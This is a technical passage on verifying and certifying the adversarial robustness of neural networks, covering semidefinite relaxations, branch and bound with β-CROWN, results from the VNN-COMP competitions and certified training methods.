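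Mao and colleagues prove that joint constraints also have a barrier. In their example, a hidden layer has two outputs, u₁ and u₂, which can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over the possible outputs is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. A convex relaxation that treats each layer separately therefore can't give a lower bound above 0, even if it constrains all the neurons in a layer jointly and as tightly as a convex set allows.

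The error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together does not remove the problem in general. Mao and colleagues describe two ways around it. The first rewrites the network with extra ReLU neurons that leave its output unchanged but make the relaxation exact. The number of extra neurons grows only polynomially, and no single-neuron relaxation can be made exact this way. The second divides the input set into convex pieces and bounds each one separately, which takes fewer pieces with joint constraints than with single-neuron ones.

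### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons without requiring anyone to choose groups. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of a ReLU with input a and output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0.

The last condition contains products, which a linear program can't handle. The relaxation introduces a new variable for each product of two values in the network and arranges these variables in a matrix P. If the entries are actual products, vᵀPv is nonnegative for every vector v, because it is the square of a weighted sum. The relaxation keeps this condition, called positive semidefiniteness, but doesn't require the entries to be actual products.

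Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the same two hidden neurons as in the running example, but with the ball centred on (0, 0). The maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε. Separate triangles give an upper bound of 3ε, and the semidefinite relaxation gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. In the running example at a radius of 0.45, the semidefinite relaxation raises the bound against class 2 from −0.1 to about 0.04, which is enough for a proof. But for a single neuron, the triangle is the tighter relaxation.

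The method was tested on a four-layer MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, at a radius of 0.1. The semidefinite bound certified 82% of 1,000 images, and linear programming certified none. Under an attack, 91% were still classified correctly. The semidefinite program averaged 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program averaged 5 minutes. Both used intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, which probably explains part of the linear program's failure.

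Standard semidefinite solvers need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020) makes the memory proportional to the number of neurons instead. The method uses the dual, where a valid bound requires only non-negative multipliers and the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. An iterative algorithm estimates that eigenvalue by passing vectors forward and backward through the network, which avoids storing the matrix.

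An estimate of the smallest eigenvalue can be too high, which would make the bound invalid. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use estimates only while they improve the multipliers, and compute the eigenvalue with a non-iterative method for the final certificate. On a large convolutional network, an estimate takes 0.2 seconds and the final computation takes 5 minutes. They tested 500 images per network:

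| Network and training | Radius | Certified by linear programming | Certified by the semidefinite dual | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained with a linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 79.4% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 26.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
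| CIFAR10, convolutional, about 10,000 neurons, mixed training | 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, about 20,000 neurons, trained on adversarial examples | 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

The semidefinite bound helps most on networks that were not trained to be certifiable. For the network trained with a linear-programming bound, it gains less than one point. On a single graphics card, the runs took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and 3 hours for a convolutional one. The method needs only modest memory, but its bounds get looser as networks grow, so it is still not effective for very large ones.

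### Running cheap methods first

A positive bound from any sound method proves robustness against the wrong class it covers, so different methods can handle different classes. In the example, optimising α proves robustness against class 3, and only class 2 needs a joint constraint or a semidefinite bound.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, apply this idea to whole test sets. Their cascade tries linear programming on each image and runs the semidefinite method only if that fails to certify the image. They tested it at a radius of 0.1 on two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The semidefinite method alone certified 88% of images on both networks and took 329 minutes per image. The cascade also certified 88%, but took 191 minutes per image on one network and 59 on the other.

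The time saved depends on how many images linear programming certifies. It certified 42% of images on the first network, leaving 58% for the slower semidefinite method, and 58% of 329 minutes is 191. On the second network, the paper's results table gives 82% and its text gives 88%. The reported time of 59 minutes is 18% of 329, which matches the table. The exact match suggests that Maleki and colleagues calculated these times from averages instead of timing the cascade directly. The percentage savings would also hold for a faster semidefinite solver, provided that linear programming still took little time by comparison.

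They also run the semidefinite method in stages, starting with fewer constraints. For one image, a version with fewer constraints proved robustness against eight of the nine wrong classes, so only one class needed the full version. These stages and a shortcut that skips constraints of little value cut the average time to 111 minutes on the first network and 35 on the second, and the 88% result was unchanged for both.

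A cascade can certify more images than any of its methods alone. In another test, linear programming certified 14% of images, the semidefinite method 22%, and the cascade 36%. In theory, the semidefinite method is tighter and should have certified every image that linear programming did, but its solver failed to converge on some of them. SDP-CROWN, a method from 2025, combines the two approaches more closely by adding semidefinite constraints to CROWN's backward pass. Maleki and colleagues describe it as much tighter than CROWN and still able to handle deep networks.

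### Choosing a method

A sensible order is to run an attack and CROWN on every image, then optimise α for the images still undecided. If the attack succeeds, the image needs no further work. If the bound stops rising while still below zero, the next step depends on the network's size and how many neurons are still unstable. The limits below are rough because they combine results from different networks and hardware.

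| Situation after optimising α | Next method | Time to allow per image |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen unstable neurons or fewer | Case splitting | Seconds to an hour |
| Many unstable neurons, about 1,000 neurons in total | Semidefinite dual | Up to 15 minutes on a graphics card |
| Many unstable neurons, 10,000 to 20,000 in total | Semidefinite dual, or joint constraints on selected neurons if time is short | Up to 3 hours for the semidefinite dual |
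| Many unstable neurons in a larger network | Retraining for certification, or a smaller radius if the hazard allows it | Not applicable |

A network with a low certified share at the α stage may do much better with a tighter method. The certified share of the convolutional MNIST network rose from 0.4% with linear programming to 87.8% with the semidefinite dual. When the certified share is far below accuracy under attack, a tighter method is worth trying on a small sample. At 3 hours per image, certifying 10,000 images would take one graphics card more than three years. A random sample of 500 would take about two months, and a certified share of 40% on that sample would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

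## Splitting into cases until the property is proved or refuted

At a radius of 0.45, the dual bound for the example network is −0.1 against class 2, and no choice of multipliers can raise it. Splitting the ball by the sign of the second neuron's input, a₂ = x₁ − x₂, solves this by removing the triangle. One case has a₂ ≥ 0 and the other has a₂ ≤ 0. Every input in the ball belongs to at least one case, so proving the property in both cases proves it for the whole ball.

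- If a₂ ≥ 0, the neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.1.
- If a₂ ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.6.

Both bounds are positive, and optimising α already settled class 3, so the input has a certificate at 0.45. The bound of 0.1 is exact, but the bound of 0.6 is too low. It comes from the point (0.55, 0.05), which is outside the second case because a₂ is 0.5 there. The lowest margin within that case is 1.1, at (0.55, 0.55).

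At a radius of 0.55, x₂ can fall to −0.05, and the margin 2x₂ in the first case can fall to −0.1. This case contains no relaxed neuron, so a real input reaches that minimum. One such input is (1, −0.05), where the scores are 0.95, 1.05 and −0.05 and the network chooses class 2. The property is false at that radius, so no certificate exists.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers automate this reasoning with branch and bound, a standard method from optimisation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works with dual bounds. The program keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole ball.

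1. Search for a counterexample with an attack. If the attack finds an input with a margin of zero or less, stop and report the property as false.
2. Compute a dual bound for every new case and remove the cases with a positive bound.
3. If no open case remains, stop and report the property as proved.
4. Choose an open case, split it in two and go back to step 1.

If time runs out before the property is proved or refuted, the answer is "unknown". De Palma and colleagues' stopping rule mistakenly ends the search when the lowest margin found so far becomes positive instead of negative.

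For a ReLU network, the search must end because there are finitely many neurons, and once a case fixes each of them as active or inactive, the case is an ordinary linear program. The pseudocode in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports "false" if the bound is still negative at that point, which is correct only if the bound is the exact minimum for the case. For example, against class 3 at a radius of 0.45, the margin when a₂ ≤ 0 is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The minimum of this expression over the whole ball, including points where a₂ > 0, is −0.4, so a program that used this quick bound would reject a true property.

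The program can also split the range of an input instead of fixing a neuron. Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.73 for the two halves, which proves the example against class 2. Splitting x₁ at 1 leaves one half with a bound of −0.03, so that half needs another split. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. For convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons, De Palma and colleagues report that splitting neurons works better. They choose the neuron by combining a quick-to-compute score with fast dual bounds, and their complete system cut average verification times by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier systems.

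### β-CROWN: one more multiplier for each split

The quick bounds above are loose because they ignore the condition that defines the case. β-CROWN adds that condition to the dual bound. If a₂ ≤ 0, then βa₂ is at most zero for every β ≥ 0, so adding it to the margin can't make the result too high. Against class 2, the sum is

x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 + β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

For β between 0 and 1, its minimum over the ball is 0.6 + 0.5β. At β = 1 this gives 1.1, the exact minimum for the case. Against class 3, the same multiplier raises the bound from −0.4 to 0.1. The program optimises β and α together by gradient ascent.

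Fixing a neuron changes the dual network only slightly. A neuron fixed as inactive passes back −β instead of 0, and one fixed as active passes back ν̂ + β instead of ν̂. Neither adds a triangle penalty to J.

All cases use the same network weights and differ only in their limits, fixed neurons and multipliers. A graphics card can therefore process many backward passes as one large matrix calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on this method, can bound tens of thousands of input regions at once.

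### Cutting planes and Clip-and-Verify

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes only impossible points from the relaxation, such as the joint constraint z₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.05 from the previous section. GCP-CROWN gives each cutting plane its own multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for splits, and can take its cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS, a later method, derives them from branch and bound. For example, if the program has proved every case in which neuron 3 is active and neuron 8 is inactive, no counterexample can have that combination, so a constraint can exclude it from the remaining cases.

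Recomputing every neuron's limits after each split takes too long, so existing programs mostly keep the limits they computed at the start. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens those limits using constraints that the program already has.

The simpler version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs. In the example at a radius of 0.45, the linear bound against class 2 is (2x₁ + 16x₂ − 2.8)/9. It is positive wherever x₁ + 8x₂ is greater than 1.4, so the property holds there. In the rest of the ball, x₁ is at most 1 because x₂ is at least 0.05, and x₂ is at most 0.10625 because x₁ is at least 0.55. The remaining box covers about 3% of the ball. Inside it, a₂ is at least 0.44, so the second neuron is always active. The margin is therefore 2x₂, which is at least 0.1, so clipping proves the property without any split.

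Complete clipping instead computes a new limit for each chosen neuron. With a single constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β. Its slope changes only where an input's coefficient changes sign, so the program can sort these points and find the maximum exactly. In the second case of the example, the bound rises as 0.6 + 0.5β until β = 1, where the coefficient of x₂ reaches zero, and then falls. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics card. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even though they stopped it after ten iterations.

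Fewer cases do not always mean less time. On a set of drone-controller properties, complete clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On networks for database and video systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds on those networks.

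For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues compared the share of properties that each combination proved:

| Network | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cutting planes | With BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, radius 0.3 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, mixed training, 2/255 | 42.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR10, larger convolutional, trained on adversarial examples, 2/255 | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
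| CIFAR100, residual | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 67.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

On the two CIFAR10 networks, the semidefinite dual from the previous section certified 39.6% and 32.8% of images, taking up to three hours per image. Branch and bound with cutting planes certified 48.0% and 51.0%, averaging 9 to 11 seconds per certified image. The two methods were tested on different samples of images, but the gap is large enough that an engineer should try branch and bound first on networks of 10,000 to 20,000 neurons, even if many of the neurons are unstable.

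### Why the search can run out of time

Each split can turn one case into two, so fixing k neurons along every path produces 2ᵏ cases. Bounds usually become positive long before every neuron is fixed. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 cases for a small MNIST network and 2,535 for a deeper one. Harder properties need far more. Zhou and colleagues needed 1.1 billion cases and 22 hours to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and without clipping, the verifier did not finish this proof within three days. Splitting 30 times on every path would produce roughly the same number of cases. At the same speed of about 14,000 cases per second, 40 splits would take about two and a half years.

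The bound normally rises with each split, but it can fall if the program finds worse multipliers for the new case than for the old one. In Ren and colleagues' tests of α,β-CROWN, the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths for four networks and 72% for the fifth. Because the bound usually doesn't fall, their program saves time by fixing several neurons at once, checking whether the resulting case is proved, and searching back for the earliest point on the path where the proof succeeds. This cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

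Most users encounter exponential growth as a timeout. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. These 5% used about 35 days of computing.

Timeouts can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. One seven-layer CIFAR10 network in this test had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255, with 6.6% of images undecided. A wider version had 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second.

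The number of cases depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove. An engineer whose verifier times out should therefore check whether the exported network contains unnecessary ReLUs.

### The 2025 competition

The best public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of properties with a total time limit, normally six hours, and all tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got none for a timeout.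 The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

On the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The table shows what α,β-CROWN solved on ten benchmarks from both tracks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
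|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers, fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Wear of aircraft parts, convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 100% |
| Malware classifiers, mostly convolutional | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 85% |
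| CIFAR100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Traffic signs, weights limited to ±1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

A high share of solved properties does not mean that the networks are robust, because finding a counterexample also counts as solving a property. α,β-CROWN solved 95.6% of the traffic-sign properties, all by finding counterexamples. The shares are not certified accuracies either. The CIFAR100 benchmark is harder than a random sample because it leaves out images that the plain CROWN bound can prove robust, and it allows only 100 seconds per image.

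The ranking probably makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, and participants could choose settings for their tools in advance. NeuralSAT's developers say it ran without such tuning, so its result may be a better guide to the performance an engineer would get on a new network.

### Wrong answers

Even with a penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer, a tool gains by guessing if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. SobolBox reports a property as proved if it finds no violation among sampled and optimised inputs, although this only tests the property. On the sentence classifiers, it gave 21 wrong answers and still scored 64 out of 100.

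Under the main scoring, SobolBox gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, NeuralSAT gave 5, CORA 2 and the other tools none. This undercounts the errors, because at least 19 of the 200 CIFAR100 properties counted as both true and false. NNV received credit for proving 190 of them and α,β-CROWN for refuting 29. Under the organisers' second scoring, which allows for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs count as wrong and its score on this benchmark falls from 100 to 0. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

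SoundnessBench tests for such errors. In 2025 it contained 50 properties, all false, with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, though its team built the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18 as proved. The main scoring awarded points for all of these false proofs, 30 between the two tools. Under the second scoring, the number of wrong answers rises to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 2 for PyRAT and 437 for SobolBox. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum have none under either scoring. Anyone who receives a certificate should therefore ask which tool and method produced it and how that tool did on properties with known answers.

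### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the next edition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third, followed by NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple, ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate.

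SuperSimple, which placed ninth, does not split. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the property. It finished ahead of some tools that do split, partly because it entered every benchmark and they did not.

The organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples by requiring the input to satisfy the property's limits exactly. A tool still earns full points if the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to overrule another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore earn points for opposite answers to a borderline property.

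### The largest networks with complete proofs

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, is the largest network in the 2025 competition for which a tool completed a proof. Tools proved 17 of its 18 properties, but the properties range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, so the proofs do not establish robustness to usefully large noise across the whole image. An aircraft-industry benchmark had 1.2 million inputs, but the tools refuted all six of its properties, and finding a counterexample is usually much easier than proving that none exists.

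The size of a network is a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN proved only 62.5% of their properties, at a radius of 1/255. Attention, the operation that defines a transformer, multiplies values that all depend on the input and passes the results through smooth functions. Fixing a neuron as active or inactive makes a ReLU linear, but no finite number of splits does the same for a product or a smooth curve, so the verifier has to keep dividing their ranges into smaller pieces. The benchmark's networks had already been simplified to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use an easier operation in place of the standard layer normalisation. On a similar set, clipping raised the share of properties proved only from 59% to 61%.

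None of the 2025 benchmarks involves verifying a language model. The sentence classifiers come closest. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then assigns those 30 numbers to one of two classes. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks only the small network. The set of inputs is the smallest box around the numbers for a sentence and its automatically generated rewordings. Another rewording may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. A proof therefore covers the small network's output for every point in the box, but not how the language model would represent a new sentence.

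## Training a network that can be certified

The methods in the previous three sections take the network's weights as given, and they often fail if the network was not trained with certification in mind. Wong and Kolter showed this on MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1. They trained two small convolutional networks with the same architecture, one normally and the other to keep the dual bound high.

| Training | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack | Guaranteed ceiling on the error |
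|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On the dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

A ceiling of 100% means that no test image had a certificate, not even the 18% that withstood the attack. Training on the dual bound makes the network more robust and tightens the bound. The largest radius that Wong and Kolter could certify for correctly classified images rose from about 0.007 to about 0.1.

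Training on adversarial examples makes a network harder to attack but usually leaves the bounds loose. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a CIFAR10 network this way. The network classified 88% of ordinary images correctly and 73% under attack at 2/255. Branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For a similar network on TinyImageNet, the share was 17.4%.

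### The robust loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training inputs. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. For an input of class y it equals

log(1 + Σ exp(f_i − f_y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes i. It is small when every margin is large. For a robust network, the quantity to reduce is the highest loss anywhere in the ball, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification. Wong and Kolter's Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on it:

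max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x′), y) ≤ L(−J(x), y).

Here J(x) is the list of dual bounds, one per class, with 0 for the correct class. The right-hand side is the robust loss. The theorem covers any loss that stays the same when all scores rise equally and never falls when a wrong class's score rises. The proof begins by subtracting the correct class's score from every score, which leaves the loss unchanged and turns each wrong class's score into its negative margin. That number is at most that class's entry in −J(x) everywhere in the ball, so replacing it with that entry can't lower the loss.

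In the worked example, both margins are 1 at the input (1, 0.5), so the ordinary loss is 0.551. At a radius of 0.4, the worst input is (0.6, 0.1), where both margins are 0.2 and the loss is 0.970. The dual bounds on the margins, 0.05 and 0.10625, give a robust loss of 1.047, slightly above the true worst case.

Training also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The program computes J and the intermediate bounds with additions, multiplications, divisions, absolute values and maxima. These operations all have derivatives except at isolated points, so standard software can differentiate the whole calculation.

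The gradient pushes the network toward tighter bounds as well as robustness. Suppose the score for class 2 is w × z₂ instead of z₂, with w between 0 and 1. The true worst-case margin over class 2 is then 0.7 − 0.5w, and the dual bound is 0.7 − 0.65w. Reducing w raises both, but raises the bound faster because it also reduces the error from the triangle.

Raghunathan and colleagues explain why reducing an upper bound on the worst-case loss is safer than training against an attack. If the bound is loose for some weights, the computed loss is too high and training tends to avoid those weights. An attack that misses the worst input gives a loss that is too low, which can draw training towards networks that resist only that attack.

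Raghunathan and colleagues developed a trainable certificate at the same time as Wong and Kolter, using a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. They train the dual variables together with the weights, so each step requires computing only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix for each pair of classes, rather than solving a semidefinite program. On MNIST, their network had an ordinary error of 4.2% and a guaranteed ceiling of 35% on error at a radius of 0.1. Wong and Kolter's ceiling was 5.82%, partly because their network was larger. On a network as small as Raghunathan and colleagues', Wong and Kolter's method still gave a lower ceiling, but a higher ordinary error.

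Wong and Kolter took about five hours to train the MNIST network on one graphics card, and they estimated that this required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as normal training. Accuracy fell more on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the ordinary error rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, with a certified ceiling of 34.53% on the error under attack.

### Later training methods

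Wong and colleagues made the method practical for larger networks by estimating the absolute sums in J with random projections. Gowal and colleagues then replaced the dual bound with interval arithmetic, which takes far less computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how training with interval bounds works. Training at the full radius from the start is unstable, so the radius grows from zero over many epochs (passes through the training data), while the weight in the loss shifts from ordinary inputs to the interval bound. The first version needed hundreds of epochs to grow the radius. Better starting weights and an extra penalty term later shortened this period, and De Palma grows the radius for 80 of 160 epochs for CIFAR10 at 2/255.

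CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and uses a CROWN backward pass only for the final margins. This avoids the part of a full dual bound that takes the most computation.

Newer methods combine intervals with attacks. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compare the main ones:

- SABR runs an attack to find a bad input, then computes interval bounds over a small box around it instead of over the whole ball.
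- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss.

These losses differ on the example network, even for the same input and weights. For SABR, suppose the box is a tenth as wide as the ball. The attack finds (0.6, 0.1), so the box is centred at (0.64, 0.14) to keep it inside the ball. Within this box the second neuron is always active, and interval arithmetic shows that both margins are at least 0.12.

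| Training loss | Value at a radius of 0.4 | Guaranteed upper bound on the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.551 | No |
| Adversarial, if the attack finds the worst input | 0.970 | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.019 | Yes |
| SABR | 1.020 | No |
| Dual bound with fixed α | 1.047 | Yes |
| MTL-IBP with equal weights | 1.199 | No |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.428 | Yes |

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses happen to be above the worst-case loss here, but they can fall below it on other inputs, particularly if the attack misses the worst perturbation. A low training loss is therefore no longer evidence of robustness, but the certificates are unaffected because a sound verifier proves them after training.

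The best weight for the interval loss depends heavily on the perturbation radius. De Palma uses a weight of 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR10 at a radius of 2/255, and 0.5 at 8/255.

The latest methods add a teacher, a network already trained on adversarial examples. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the new network learns to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, in which the new network learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Both methods keep an interval term so that a verifier can certify the new network.

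### Why looser bounds can train better

Interval bounds are much looser than CROWN's, yet training with them can produce a network that can be certified on more images. On CIFAR10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, Mao and colleagues certified 35.3% of images for a network trained with interval bounds and 32.6% for one trained with CROWN-IBP.

One explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) measured how the bounds change as the weights change, and found more jumps with CROWN than with other relaxations. The cause is CROWN's rule for α, which switches between 0 and 1. For a neuron with input limits −1 and 1.01, the rule sets α = 1, so the lower bound on the neuron's output is −1. If a tiny change in the weights reduces the upper limit to 0.99, the rule sets α = 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0, which cannot be predicted from the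 gradient.

DeepZ, the relaxation behind Wong and Kolter's bound, has no jumps, but it is very sensitive, so small changes in the weights can change the bound a lot. In the 2021 experiments, its sensitivity was high from early in training. Neither jumps nor sensitivity is as much of a problem for interval arithmetic.

Another explanation is that the network adapts to the bound. In the example, interval arithmetic is loose because both hidden neurons depend on the same inputs. If z₁ depended only on x₁ and z₂ only on x₂, the interval bound on z₁ − z₂ would be exact. Training on interval bounds favours weights that make the bounds nearly exact, but this restricts what the network can learn and so lowers its accuracy. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites proofs that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate essentially any function, and that interval certification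 nevertheless has fundamental limits.

The restriction matters most at small radii, where Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. Branch and bound can certify these networks even though interval arithmetic cannot.

Looser relaxations are not always better for training. Melis and colleagues write that training on tighter relaxations consistently does worse, but Kaulen and colleagues found otherwise after carefully tuning each method's settings. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the tighter CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for intervals alone. At 8/255, intervals were ahead by one percentage point. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues also found that tighter relaxations do better for small maximum-norm radii and for Euclidean balls (*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training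 with convex relaxations*, 2023).

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares the best published results with networks that have no useful certificates. All of them use the same seven-layer convolutional design, except SortNet and the networks for the 1,000-class photographs, which differ slightly. The adversarially trained networks are the strongest in Mao and colleagues' comparison, except for the 1,000-class photographs, where the network is De Palma's teacher.

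| Images and radius | Normal training: ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training: ordinary / under attack | Certified training: ordinary / certified | Certified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 89.2% / 72.4% | 79.2% / 65.1% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 79.0% / 42.5% | 53.7% / 35.8% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 79.0% / 42.5% | 54.8% / 40.4% | SortNet |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% / 33.2% | 39.8% / 30.7% | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues |
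| ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1,000 classes, 1/255 | Not reported | 40.3% / 25.3% | 28.6% / 14.1% | CC-Dist |

SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. A margin can then fall by at most 2ε, so any input with a margin above 2ε is certified without a dual bound.

Progress has been uneven. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the guaranteed upper bound on the error has fallen from Wong and Kolter's 5.82% to 1.47%, for a network with an ordinary error of 0.75%. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, well-tuned interval training still certifies 35.4% of test images, within half a percentage point of the best ReLU network. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

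Small differences in certified accuracy between the leading methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. At 2/255, AD-CERT, CC-Dist and tuned MTL-IBP certify between 64.5% and 65.1% of 10,000 images, each with a standard error of about half a percentage point. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy fell from 64.6% to 59.8%.

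The published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR10 search using separate images to choose the settings, every resulting trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy at 2/255 was worse. A company that wants its certified accuracy to count as evidence should not use its test images to choose any training settings.

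The best training method also depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several published configurations for CIFAR10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, without branch and bound. Plain interval training certified 53.2% of images, MTL-IBP 50.1% and SABR 46.3%. The newer methods beat interval training only when branch and bound has time to run. This matters for systems that need certificates in operation, because De Palma considers branch and bound too slow to run on each input. Even offline, checking the networks for the reduced ImageNet photographs took about 12 days.

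### The cost in accuracy

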